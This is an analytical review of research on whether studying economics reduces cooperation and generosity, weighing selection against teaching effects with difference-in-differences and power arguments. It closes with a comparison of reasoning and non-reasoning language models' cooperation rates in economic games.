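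Frank and colleagues replied in 1996 with an argument about expectations. According to Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde in *Economics Students* (2021), the argument started from the premise that economics training encourages the belief that people are self-interested, which neither side seemed to dispute. People who expect a partner to defect usually defect as well. In a questionnaire from the 1993 paper, 30 of 31 economics students and 36 of 41 others said they would defect if they expected their partner to. Frey and Meier quote Frank and colleagues as saying that "a heavy burden of proof" lies with anyone who denies that the training inhibits cooperation.

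The argument plausibly explains how teaching could change behaviour, but it includes no measure of how far students' expectations move or how much that changes their choices. It also explains little about the letters, since a finder has no partner whose move they need to predict. Expectations can't account for the whole gap in the prisoner's dilemma either. In the same questionnaire, 58% of the economics students said they would defect even if they knew for certain that their partner would cooperate, against 34% of the others. Those answers were hypothetical, however, and Yezer and colleagues had just shown that such answers can be far from what people actually do.

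Professional economists provide another test because they have studied far more economics than any undergraduate. The American Economic Association charges higher dues to members with higher incomes but lets them report their own income, so members can save money by understating it. *The American Economic Association Dues Structure* (Beil and Laband, 1996) found some cheating but substantial compliance. *Are Economists More Selfish Than Other 'Social' Scientists?* (Laband and Beil, 1999) extended the comparison to sociologists and political scientists, whose associations had similar income-based dues.

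*Are Economists Selfish?* (2004) summarises a study by Laband and Beil, who surveyed members of professional associations about their incomes and compared the answers with the incomes members declared when paying dues. If 40% of an association's members report top-bracket incomes in the survey but only 30% pay the top rate, about a quarter of the high earners must be underpaying. By this measure, Laband and Beil found economists more honest than political scientists and, especially, sociologists.

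Part of that difference may come from the dues themselves. If a false declaration saves a sociologist more than it saves an economist, sociologists have more reason to cheat even if the two are equally honest. Frey and Meier note that no significant difference remains after allowing for this. The survey may also miss some cheating, since a member who lies to the association may repeat the lie to a researcher. Even so, members who pay full dues are paying for something that all members share, which makes this study closer to a public goods game than the lost-letter study is. If economics training greatly weakened people's willingness to pay their share, the effect ought to show among these economists.

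### How a gap can arise before the first lecture

A gap in cooperation between economics students and other students can come entirely from who chooses to study economics. Suppose 100 students enrol in economics and 100 in other subjects, and on the first day 50 of the economics students and 60 of the others would contribute in a public goods game. If nobody changes their mind over three years of lectures, a researcher who tests both groups just before graduation will find cooperation rates of 50% and 60%. The researcher could mistake this ten-point selection effect for an effect of the economics degree.

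Other histories lead to the same result. In each row below, the other students' courses have no effect. A minus sign means that economics students cooperate less.

| Gap on arrival | Effect of the economics course | Gap at graduation |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 0 | −10 points |
| 0 | −10 points | −10 points |
| −15 points | +5 points | −10 points |

In the third row, the course makes students more cooperative, but a comparison at graduation still makes it look harmful. The comparison also depends on what the other students study. If anthropology or nursing raised cooperation by ten points and economics had no effect, two groups that were equally cooperative on arrival would differ by ten points at graduation. The prisoner's dilemma results by year of study resemble this pattern.

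Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers measured. Frank and colleagues could adjust for sex and year of study, but they had no record of ability or of how cooperative each student had been before university. Some adjustments also remove part of the effect being studied. If economics courses lower cooperation by making students expect less cooperation from their partners, comparing only students with equal expectations will hide that part of the effect. Adjusting for familiarity with the game can cause the same problem, because students may have learned about the game in the course.

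Espín and colleagues surveyed 600 students at the University of Granada in early 2010, of whom 204 were studying economics or business. Students rated how much they agreed that they worried about other people having less money than they had, and not about how much they had themselves. Economics and business students were less likely to agree than other students, after adjustment for sex, age and household income. The gap was already present in the first year and was no wider among older students.

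Another question was whether higher unemployment benefits would make fewer people willing to work. First-year students in the two groups gave similar answers, but older students in economics and business were much more likely to say yes than older students in the other group. Espín and colleagues conclude that less compassionate students choose economics, and that the courses then change what they believe about other people. Both findings rely on self-reports and compare different students at different stages. The first-year students had also probably attended several months of lectures by early 2010, so the gap that looks like selection may be partly an effect of teaching.

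## Students followed over time

Researchers can better separate selection from teaching by testing the same students before the first lecture and again after the course. Subtracting the first result from the second removes the effect of whatever made a student more or less generous on arrival, such as temperament or upbringing. Some of the remaining change might have happened without the course, so researchers also follow students on a different course and subtract their change too.

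### How difference-in-differences works

Let E₀ and E₁ be the economics students' averages before and after the course, and C₀ and C₁ the comparison group's averages at the same times. The difference-in-differences estimate of the course's effect is

(E₁ − E₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

Suppose the averages are cooperation rates in a public goods game:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students | 50% | 46% | −4 points |
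| Other students | 60% | 62% | +2 points |

The estimate is −4 − 2, or −6 points. The ten-point gap on arrival does not affect this estimate, but a researcher who tested both groups only after the course would find a gap of 16 points.

This calculation assumes that without the course, the economics students' rate would have risen by 2 points, as the other group's did, and reached 52%. Nobody can observe whether it would have. If it would have dropped by 4 points anyway, perhaps because the second test fell in a week of economics exams, the course had no effect, but the formula still gives −6. The assumption is easier to believe if the two groups' rates moved together for several terms before the course, but students who start economics in their first term have no such history. Comparing successive checkpoints of one model with those of another requires the same assumption.

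An estimate near zero can mean that a course has no effect, or that the study was too small to find one. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, helps distinguish the two. As a rule of thumb, researchers have a four in five chance of a statistically significant result only if the true effect is at least 2.8 times the standard error. With a standard error of 3 points, they would usually detect a fall of 8 points but miss a fall of 3. An estimate of zero would be compatible with effects anywhere from −6 to +6 points.

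### Honesty questions at Cornell

Frank and colleagues surveyed two introductory microeconomics classes and an introductory astronomy class at Cornell University in the first and last weeks of the autumn term. One question described a business owner who receives ten computers but is billed for nine. Students estimated how likely the owner was to report the mistake and how likely they would be to report it themselves. The other question asked how likely a stranger would be to return a lost envelope containing $100, and how likely the student would be to return one. An answer counted as "less honest" if the probability was lower in December than in September.

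The first microeconomics instructor worked on game theory and stressed the prisoner's dilemma in lectures. The second specialized in the economy of Maoist China and put less weight on game theory, but assigned a mainstream textbook. More students moved towards less honest answers in the game theorist's class than in the other economics class, and the astronomy students moved least. The two economics classes had almost identical average answers at the start, so the game theorist's students do not seem to have been more cynical to begin with.

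We would expect this ordering if lessons about self-interest matter, but the evidence for it is weak. Frank and colleagues present the results as a bar chart without class sizes or significance tests. If each class had 100 students and 30% of the astronomy students became less honest, the standard error of a difference between two classes would be about 6.5 points, and a test would probably detect only differences of around 18 points or more. The chart also counts a drop from 90% to 89% the same as a drop from 90% to 20%, and leaves out students who became more honest. With one class per instructor, we can't separate the effect of the lectures' content from other differences between the teachers or classes.

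Two of the four questions ask what other people would do. A student whose answers to those fall has changed their beliefs about others, but may be just as honest as before. The other two ask about the student's own conduct, which is closer to cooperation, but they are still hypothetical, and in Yezer and colleagues' experiment lost envelopes were returned much less often than students predicted.

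### Donations at the University of Zurich

*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) analyzes 96,783 real donation decisions by 28,586 students at the University of Zurich over five semesters from late 1998. Each semester, the registration form invited students to give 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) to a fund for cheap student loans and 5 francs (about $3) to a fund for foreign students. Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

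Much of this gap existed before any teaching. On the first form, which new students fill in before their first lecture, 68.0% of economics students and 72.8% of the others gave. Students from secondary schools with an economic orientation were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to give, other things equal, but those schools might have either attracted less generous pupils or made their pupils less generous.

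The gap then seems to widen with study, from 3.9 points in the basic stage, which takes about two years, to 13.9 points in the main stage that follows. But many students fail the exam between the two stages, so the main stage contains a different set of people. Frey and Meier therefore compared each student only with their own earlier and later decisions. Students who always gave or never gave add no information to that comparison, so it relies on the 7,129 people who changed their decision at least once.

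Among students who changed their decision at least once, each further semester of economics lowered the log-odds of giving by 0.023. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.029, so the estimate could easily be due to chance. For a student who would otherwise give half the time, six semesters of economics would reduce that to about 47% (95% confidence interval 38% to 55%). Frey and Meier would have had a good chance of detecting a fall of about 12 percentage points over those three years. If the three quarters of students who never changed their decision were unaffected, the overall rate would then fall by about 3 points. The test is sensitive by the standards of the subject, but it could still have missed a modest effect on the students who wavered.

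One result in the same analysis is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that teaching had no effect. After their first decision, students outside economics became more likely to give, while economics students barely changed. For people who gave half the time at the start, the estimates imply a rise to about 60% outside economics. Frey and Meier describe this as a first-semester effect that economists lack. Under the difference-in-differences formula, it is a statistically significant negative effect of about 10 percentage points.

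During the first semester, students attend lectures but also meet their fellow students. Newcomers have not yet met them when they fill in the first form, and Frey and Meier think this explains why newcomers give less. Economics students may make friends more slowly or care less about the friends they make, or the introductory lectures may hold back a rise in giving that would otherwise occur, as the prisoner's dilemma results from Cornell also suggested. The raw percentages don't support that reading, since the gap is slightly smaller over the whole basic stage than at the first decision. However, they mix students who stayed with students who left, the problem that the comparison within students was meant to solve.

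The results for economics and business students favour selection over training. Zurich students choose between the two subjects only after the basic-stage exam. Frey and Meier found that 73% of those who later chose economics had given in the basic stage, compared with 61% of those who later chose business. Business students appeared to become 7.6 percentage points less likely to give on entering the main stage, but this fall disappeared when each student's decisions were compared with their own earlier ones.

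The choice of comparison group also matters. Veterinary students' giving fell by 8.0 points relative to arts students' on entry to the main stage, slightly more than business students' did, although veterinary lectures are unlikely to teach the free-rider problem. Computer science is the subject closest to a language model's formal training, and its students' giving fell by 3.8 points on the same measure, which was not statistically significant. These figures come from different people before and after the exam, so they have the same weakness as the original 13.9-point gap.

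### Donations at the University of Washington

*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) applied the Zurich method to 8,743 students at the University of Washington. Each quarter, the class registration website asked students whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied on tuition and financial aid. *The Dismal Education* (Bauman, 2011) reports that about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter between 1999 and 2002, compared with 8% of other arts and science majors. For Affordable Tuition Now, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

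The records showed when each student took economics classes, so Bauman and Rose could examine whether giving changed afterwards. Giving fell significantly among non-majors who took economics, but not among economics majors. Bauman suggests that the non-majors suffered a "loss of innocence", while the majors had either lost their innocence in high school or never had it.

That reading relies on a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another, which don't show that the groups responded differently. Suppose that economics classes cut donations by a fifth in both groups, from 5% to 4% among majors and from 8% to 6.4% among non-majors. A researcher would need about 6,700 independent decisions before the classes and as many after to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall among majors, but only about 4,100 at each point to detect it among non-majors. The majors are also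 presumably the smaller group, so the same proportional effect could easily be statistically significant only among non-majors.

The effect on non-majors is also open to doubt. A sociology student who takes microeconomics in the third year may have started planning a career in business, and that change could reduce donations to activists with or without the class. Following the same person over time controls only for traits that don't change. Bauman and Rose accounted for age, race and gender, according to Bauman's website post *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, but registration records do not show when a student's plans changed.

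What the donations measure is also open to dispute. Bauman argues that a purely self-interested student would keep the $3 regardless of the groups' value to society, so students who give are not purely self-interested. But students who stop giving may not have become more selfish, since a course might have persuaded them that cheap tuition is bad policy.

### Games before and after one semester

Games for real money avoid most of that ambiguity. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues followed students in four intermediate microeconomics courses and a nutrition course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They presented early results in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (2019), and the finished article appeared online in 2023. The students played a dictator game and a trust game at the beginning and end of one semester. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter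 increases it, and the receiver decides how much to return. The students could also earn money by correctly guessing what other players would do.

In regression form, the difference-in-differences estimate becomes

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γPostₜ + β(Econᵢ × Postₜ) + uᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is student i's result in survey round t. The term αᵢ covers everything about student i that stays the same, γ is the change that both groups share, β is the extra change among economics students, and uᵢₜ is chance variation. Post is one in the second survey, Econ is one for economics students, and both are otherwise zero.

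*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) has a final sample of 207 of the 295 students enrolled. The economics students were slightly less generous than the nutrition students at the start, and the two groups then changed by similar amounts. The estimated effects on generosity, reciprocity and beliefs about other people were all close to zero, whichever economics course the students had taken.

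How much this rules out depends on the sample size. An earlier version of the sample had 156 economics students and only 46 nutrition students. The only standard error in the 2019 presentation is 0.13 standard deviations, for a question about immigration. If the estimates for the games were about as precise, the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.36 standard deviations, which is 18 percentage points for a yes-or-no choice that half of people make. The gap between economics majors and other students in Frank and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma was almost 22 points, so a single semester would have to produce most of a gap that large for the study to detect it reliably.

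One result near that limit concerned immigration. Economics students' support for a highly restrictive policy rose by 0.33 standard deviations relative to that of the nutrition students. After Girardi and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, the probability of such a result by chance was 9%, above the usual 5% threshold. They call for more research before anyone relies on the result.

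### Why the results differ

Economics courses differ in what they teach. The Cornell results suggest that lectures full of prisoner's dilemmas may make students less cooperative, while Yezer and colleagues note that economics also teaches how both sides gain from voluntary trade, which might make people more cooperative. Girardi and colleagues compared courses with different content. Two used standard textbooks, one added material on concern for others, and another used a textbook by two of the researchers that includes behavioural experiments. They found no difference in effect. However, the courses averaged only about 39 students each, so the study could reliably detect a course's effect only if it was roughly half a standard deviation or larger.

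*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023), by an economics blogger, raises another doubt about the Amherst courses. The department is well known for departing from mainstream economics, so even its conventional courses may treat self-interest more critically than courses using the same textbook elsewhere, and its students may be harder to persuade. Zurich is a better guide to ordinary teaching in this respect, since many of its textbooks were American.

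The students' earlier exposure to economics is a larger problem. Anyone in an intermediate course has normally taken an introductory one, and if that course made them less generous, the change happened before the first survey. The term αᵢ then absorbs it along with temperament and upbringing, and an effect of earlier teaching looks like selection. Girardi and colleagues acknowledge that the main effect may occur at the introductory level. This would fit the findings that giving did not rise among new economists at Zurich and fell among Washington students who took economics as a side subject. But at least one earlier study found a larger effect at the intermediate level, so the timing remains uncertain.

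Donations and games also measure different things. Few students would mistake a registration form for an economics problem, but Frey and Meier worry that economists treat laboratory games as an intelligence test and play the equilibrium they learned in class. Donations, however, depend on opinions about the cause. In an online survey of 2,321 Zurich students, economics students tended to be more critical of the two funds and further to the right politically, and both attitudes were associated with giving less. After Frey and Meier controlled for income, attitudes and expectations, economics students were more likely than others to say they gave. If teaching lowers a student's opinion of a charity, donation records will show a fall in cooperation that would not appear in a dictator game with a stranger.

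When students leave a sample, their absence can hide an effect or create a false one. At Zurich, the exam changed which students were in the main stage, and this made economics look about ten points worse than it had before. Comparing each student with themselves over time removes that error, but it doesn't show how the students who left would have changed. At Amherst, 88 of the 295 enrolled students are missing from the final sample. If the students whom the lectures made most indifferent to others were also the least willing to fill in a second survey, the average change among the rest would understate the lectures' effect.

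A recent study that did not follow individual students shows why doing so is important. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, compared first-term and final-term students of business and social work in Berlin, using games played in 2010. In the dictator game, first-term business students gave away 10.7 percentage points less of the money than first-term social work students, and final-term business students gave 17.7 points less. First-term and final-term social work students gave nearly the same share. Petersen and colleagues conclude that selection and teaching contribute about equally.

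The extra 7 points could also have arisen because generous business students dropped out. Petersen and colleagues think this unlikely because the two business cohorts gave similar answers on broad values, but a questionnaire may not measure the trait that matters in the games. Their reported standard error of 0.6 points for the first-term gap between 60 business students and 47 social work students is also doubtful. If individual gifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual calculation gives a standard error of about 4, and the extra 7 points would be of borderline statistical significance.

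Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2023) found in their review, *Self-selection or indoctrination in the study of (standard) economics*, that most researchers consider selection the better supported explanation, but they judged the findings inconclusive because of weaknesses in the methods. In a companion review, *University students, economics education, and self-interest* (2023), they noted that most studies test people only once and called for more that follow them over time. Counting studies is a poor way to settle the question, because if each study has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, about seven in ten will report finding none.

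Chinese universities admit applicants to particular subjects by exam score, which lets researchers study the effect of a whole degree without following students over time. Students just above and just below the cutoff for economics or business should be much alike when they arrive. In *Three Essays on Development in China*, Lin (2022) describes joint work with Binkai Chen and Ao Wang that compares these students. Those who got into economics or business showed no significant change in their concern for others but were more inclined to believe that other people behave selfishly. Girardi and colleagues found no such shift in beliefs, but their study covered one semester, which may be too short to produce it. Believing that others are selfish could lower people's contributions to a shared pool without changing what they give in a dictator game.

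## Experiments on people that vary the lesson or the wording

Studies that follow students over time have to assume how those students would have changed without the course. Experiments that assign a lesson at random avoid this assumption, because the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and any later gap too large to be chance can be attributed to the lesson. But most of these experiments last about an hour, while an economics degree takes years.

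### A short lesson on self-interest

In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) paid 276 students at Santa Clara University to play four games, read a short lesson on a screen, and play the games again. The computer chose one of three lessons at random. One told students that economists assume people are self-interested and try to maximize their payments, and showed how to find the choice that pays most. Another described how people actually play such games. The third, a control, explained how economists write a game down. Students learned no results until the end, so they could not react to what their partners had done.

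| Average result | Self-interest lesson: before, after | Control lesson: before, after | Extra change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rate | 41%, 18% | 37%, 26% | −12 points |
| Dictator game, gift out of $20 | $4.89, $3.10 | $5.07, $4.72 | −$1.43 |
| Ultimatum game, offer out of $20 | $8.76, $4.70 | $8.37, $7.76 | −$3.45 |
| Public goods game, contribution out of $20 | $6.99, $5.99 | $6.83, $6.45 | −$0.62 |

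The lesson used the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game as worked examples, so in those games students may have repeated the answers they had just read. The dictator game is more informative because the lesson did not mention it. Gifts still fell by an extra 7% of the money available, which suggests that students applied the assumption of self-interest to a new situation.

In the public goods game, the extra fall was only 3% of the money available and could easily be due to chance. The standard error was 58 cents, so the experiment could reliably detect only falls of about $1.60 (8%) or more, and a modest effect remains possible. Ifcher and Zarghamee suggest that students may also have been unsure how to apply two-player examples to a four-player game.

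The self-interest lesson had the heading "How to play games such as those you just played", which students could have read as an instruction from the experimenters. The lesson on how people actually play had the same heading and almost no effect, so the heading alone can't explain the results. But only the self-interest lesson included advice on how people *should* decide, and some students may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. When these students were proposers in the ultimatum game, other players refused more of their low offers, and their average earnings were about the same as the control group's.

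### A term with an economist

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, studied a much longer exposure. Yale Law School randomly assigns new students to teachers for compulsory first-term courses, and the teachers design their own syllabuses. Some contracts and torts teachers had a background in economics and emphasized efficiency, while others came from philosophy or history and paid more attention to fairness between the parties.

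In April 2007, 66 students from all three years played 50 rounds of a modified dictator game. In each round, the student divided a budget with an anonymous partner. Giving up a token might provide the partner with two tokens in one round and half a token in another. Fisman and colleagues compared students who had been in an economist's class but not a humanist's with students who had been in a humanist's class but not an economist's. They estimate that the economists' students spent about 21 percentage points less of their budgets on the partner.

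That figure comes from a Tobit model, which estimates an underlying inclination to give that can fall below zero even though a gift can't. The difference in actual gifts must have been smaller, and students gave away only about 19% of their budgets on average. The estimate's standard error is 10 points, so the data are compatible with a shift of about 1 to 41 points.

The economists' students also responded more to the price of giving. They kept everything in 75% of choices when giving was expensive and 54% when it was cheap, compared with 42% and 35% for the humanists' students. When giving was cheap, they were also slightly more likely to give away the whole budget. Economics teaching may therefore have made students both more selfish and more concerned with the total payoff. In a public goods game, greater selfishness would lower contributions, while greater concern for the total would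 raise them.

Random assignment deals with selection, but the comparison still depends on a few teachers. Only three humanists taught students in the sample, and one of them, Markovits, co-authored the study. He had taught 19 of the 30 participants who had been in a humanist's class. If his former students knew that the experiment was his, some may have behaved more generously for that reason.

In a second set of 50 rounds, the computer marked three options on each budget, including the one with the largest total payout. The gap in price sensitivity remained, although this help should have narrowed it if the economists' students had merely been better at spotting efficient choices. Students seem to have used the idea of efficiency mostly when it benefited them. With the options marked, the share of their choices that went to the largest total rose from 51% to 61% when that option required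 keeping everything, but stayed at 3% to 4% when it required giving everything away.

### One game with two names

Wording can change behaviour even when it contains no argument. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game", with identical payoffs. Roughly a third of players cooperated under the Wall Street name and two thirds under the Community name. People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, had similar results.

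A name could make players care more about their partners, which in the model of choice described earlier would raise *a*, the weight on other players' points. Or it could make them expect more cooperation, which would raise *p*, the chance that a partner cooperates. Good evidence supports the second explanation. According to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game*, the name in Liberman and colleagues' experiment also seems to have changed what players expected of each other. In a later experiment with a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game", the difference in cooperation between the two names disappeared when only one of the two players had a choice. If the Community name had simply made players feel kinder towards their partners, they should still have cooperated more.

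A game's name can matter a great deal, but the direction of its effect varies and is hard to predict for a new group of players. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), Cartwright and Drouvelis found higher contributions under the Wall Street name in a game where one player moved before the others. The effect disappeared once they accounted for players' beliefs. In the published version (2024), which covers two studies, contributions were lowest when the game had the Community name and the instructions called the players "first movers" and "second movers" instead of "leaders" and "followers". *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed results from a series of public goods games.

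### The same profits as a table and as a formula

Rubinstein (2006), in *A Sceptic's Comment on the Study of Economics*, came closer to testing the effect of mathematics itself. He asked students to imagine being vice president of a pest-control company with 196 workers it could lay off. A recession had reduced profits, but the company was still making money. The students had to recommend how many of these workers to keep.

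Some students saw a table of profits in millions of shekels. Keeping 100 workers earned 2, keeping 144 earned 1.6, keeping 170 earned 1 and keeping all 196 earned 0.4. The table also listed three options with fewer than 100 workers. Other students saw only a formula for the profit from employing x workers:

2√x − 0.1x − 8.

The formula gives nearly the same profits. Its slope, 1/√x − 0.1, is zero when x is 100, where the profit is 20 − 10 − 8 = 2. At 144 workers the profit is 24 − 14.4 − 8 = 1.6, as in the table.

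Students from four groups received one version or the other at random. In the results below, a compromise means laying off some workers, but fewer than the 96 that would maximize profit.

| Students | Table: maximum profit | Table: compromise | Table: no layoffs | Formula: maximum profit | Formula: compromise | Formula: no layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, Hebrew University | 49% | 44% | 6% | 74% | 10% | 16% |
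| Economics, Tel Aviv | 45% | 42% | 13% | 77% | 9% | 14% |
| Business (MBA), Tel Aviv | 33% | 55% | 12% | 73% | 11% | 15% |
| Mathematics, Tel Aviv | 16% | 74% | 11% | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The mathematics students' answers differed the most between the two versions. With the table, 16% of them maximized profit, close to the 13% of philosophy students who did. With the formula, 75% did, the same share as among economics students. The 59-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, based on 64 mathematics students in one version and 48 in the other. Studying mathematics doesn't seem to make people choose profit over jobs in general, but presenting the problem mathematically had a very large effect on what these students chose.

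Rubinstein thinks a mathematical exercise hides the need to balance conflicting interests. The results support a more specific version of this claim. The share of students who refused to lay off anyone was no lower with the formula, and almost all of the shift came from people who would otherwise have compromised. A student who wants to save every job can write "196" without any algebra. Finding a good compromise requires calculating the profit at several points, while the usual calculus method leads straight to 100.

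The formula also left out information that might have encouraged compromise. The table showed students the number of layoffs and the profit for each option together. A third version, with the formula and a list of the same options, would help separate the effect of mathematical notation from the effect of not listing the options.

Missing answers can't explain much of the difference. Rubinstein excluded anyone who kept fewer than 100 workers, assuming they had made a mistake. This removed 10% of answers to the formula version and 5% to the table version. Counting all the excluded formula answers as refusals to maximize profit would lower the overall share of maximizers from 75% to 67%. Slightly more students gave up on the formula version than on the table version. Those who finished the formula version took a median of 217 seconds, compared with 110 for the table version, so thinking for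 longer did not lead them to protect more jobs.

Rubinstein also asked what a real vice president would do. Among economics PhD students, mostly at Harvard, 71% of those with the formula maximized profit, but only 27% predicted that a real manager would. With the table, 41% maximized profit and 51% predicted that a manager would. The groups were small, with 28 to 45 answers each. Even so, most students with the formula chose an answer that they didn't expect a manager to choose, as they would if they were solving an exercise.

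Brosig, Heinrich and colleagues (2010), in *Laying Off or Not?*, repeated the experiment in Germany and added a question. Among economics students, 40% maximized profit when given the table and 70% when given the formula. The researchers then asked the same students what they would recommend if this were their last decision before retiring. The shares fell to 23% and 30%, and the number of layoffs no longer differed significantly between the versions. Many economics students had apparently been thinking about what the company's owners would expect of a manager. However, repeating the question with one detail changed may have hinted that the answer should change too. Among the other students, those given the formula still laid off more workers, but there were only 28 of them, all engineers, while those given the table came from many subjects.

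The layoffs question is not a social dilemma, because the vice president weighs the owners' money against the workers' jobs and the students had nothing of their own at stake. Rubinstein varied how he presented one problem, not how much mathematics anyone had practised. For language models, his experiment is therefore evidence for the mechanism of treating the game as an exercise, in which a formal-looking problem can produce a formal answer. It doesn't show that months of solving such problems would change how someone answers the version with the table.

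### Kindness or confusion

A further problem for experiments with lessons is that some people who contribute to a public goods game may not understand it. James Andreoni, in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), tried to measure how many. He had some participants play an ordinary game and paid others according to how their earnings ranked within the group.

In the four-player game described at the start, a player who contributes ends up 100 points behind one who doesn't. When pay depends on rank, one player can move up only if another moves down, and the group can't gain from cooperating, so Andreoni treated contributions here as a sign of confusion. A ranking might also make people more competitive, so he told a third set of players their rank but paid them in the ordinary way. He concluded that about three quarters of players were cooperative on average, and that about half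 of these were confused about the incentives while the other half understood them and cooperated out of kindness.

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, which have no welfare to care about. The players still divided into the usual types. Some contributed more when the computers did, which researchers normally interpret as fairness, and others kept their money. People behaved similarly with computers and with humans, and those who misunderstood the game tended to cooperate more. Standard comprehension questions did not guarantee that players understood how to maximize their income. Frank and colleagues checked that every student understood the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma, but these results make that check less reassuring.

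Neither method cleanly separates error from kindness. Someone used to sharing with people may share with a computer out of habit, and that habit may be part of how they treat others. Contributions also usually fall over repeated rounds, and Kurzban and colleagues (2001) report that players learning the rules does not alone account for the decline. Andreoni suggested that some of the decline comes from "frustrated attempts at kindness", as generous players stop contributing when others don't match them.

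If some people cooperate by mistake, a lesson that only explains the rules can appear to make people selfish. Suppose 60 of 100 players contribute, 30 because they want to help the group and 30 because they wrongly think contributing earns them more. A lesson that corrects the mistake would leave 30 contributors. A randomized experiment would correctly find that the lesson lowered cooperation by 30 percentage points, even though nobody had become less kind.

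Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by having people play with both humans and computers, before and after the lesson. If the lesson only corrected mistakes, contributions should fall by about the same amount with both kinds of partner, whereas a drop caused by reduced kindness should appear only with humans.

The lesson at Santa Clara probably did more than correct students' mistakes. Gifts fell in the dictator game, where there is almost nothing to miscalculate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra fall in cooperation was 16 points among students who answered all the comprehension questions correctly, slightly more than among all students. If the lesson had worked mainly by removing errors, we would expect a smaller effect among these students, though comprehension questions are an imperfect check.

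### Prompted answers and lasting dispositions

Even a real fall in generosity may last only while the lesson is fresh. Ifcher and Zarghamee tested students within the same hour and say that how long the effect lasts is an open question. After the self-interest lesson, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 23 points both among students who had already studied economics or game theory and among those who had not. The experienced students had probably met the argument before, so the lesson may have worked more as a reminder than as new information for them. But the two groups had only 43 and 44 students, so their true responses could have differed by 20 points.

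In *Large Effects of Small Cues*, Snir, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of word cues without any lesson. Students in Israel and the United States solved a word-search puzzle before answering the table form of Rubinstein's layoffs question. Students whose puzzle contained words such as "inflation" and "monopoly" kept about 10 or 11 fewer workers than students with neutral words. In a separate experiment, words such as "solidarity" and "kindhearted" led students to keep 8 to 10 more. The effects were similar for economics students and other students.

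In the Israeli part of the first experiment, economics students kept 13 fewer workers than other students, and a five-minute puzzle changed answers by nearly as much. Finding "inflation" in a grid more likely changed which considerations came to mind first than made anyone permanently less compassionate. Psychologists have failed to reproduce many well-known results of this kind. Snir and colleagues also found a weaker effect when they used more positive economic words, so part of the original effect may have come from mood. They describe such effects as temporary, but they asked the layoffs question only once and did not measure how quickly the effect faded.

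The Yale study provides the only evidence here of an effect that lasted for months. First-year students took the courses in the autumn and played the games in April, and the older students had finished the courses more than a year before. A passing reminder is unlikely to explain a difference that remains after that long. Fisman and colleagues had too few students to check whether the difference was smaller among the older ones. A whole term with one teacher is also a much stronger treatment than a page on a screen. A brief lesson can change the answer someone gives without changing their disposition. To find out whether their disposition has changed, researchers would have to retest the same people weeks later, in a setting that does not remind them of the lesson.

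## Released models compared, with reasoning and without

The easiest way to look for an effect of formal training on language models is to give the same game to a reasoning model and a model that answers directly. Li and Shirado did this with ten released models, and the full set of experiments took about ten hours on a laptop. The two groups of models may differ for reasons unrelated to the training, just as economics students may differ from other people for reasons unrelated to studying economics.

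### Five pairs of models in six games

Li and Shirado compared a reasoning version with an ordinary version in each of five model families. Every version played each of the six games 100 times. The prompts gave the rules but no goal, and did not specify whether the players would meet again. The table shows the three games that measure giving, with the ordinary version's result before the arrow.

| Ordinary → reasoning | Public goods game, cooperation rate | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rate | Dictator game, points given out of 100 |
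|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41 → 32 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 64% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 50 → 10 |

The reasoning version gave less in all 15 comparisons. In the public goods game, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 was 76 points, with a margin of error of about 9. But the 100 trials give a precise estimate only of how each model responds to one wording. The general claim that reasoning models cooperate less is based on five pairs of models. If reasoning made no difference and each pair were equally likely to go either way, the reasoning model would cooperate less in all five about once in 32 tries.

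The size of the fall in cooperation varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed 93% of the time with its thinking mode on, so a model can reason at length and still cooperate. DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning mode, free-rode in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping its points in 97 of 100 games, yet it gave away almost half in the dictator game. It may follow a rule about equal shares that doesn't apply when both players start with 100 points, or it may expect its partner to keep their points.

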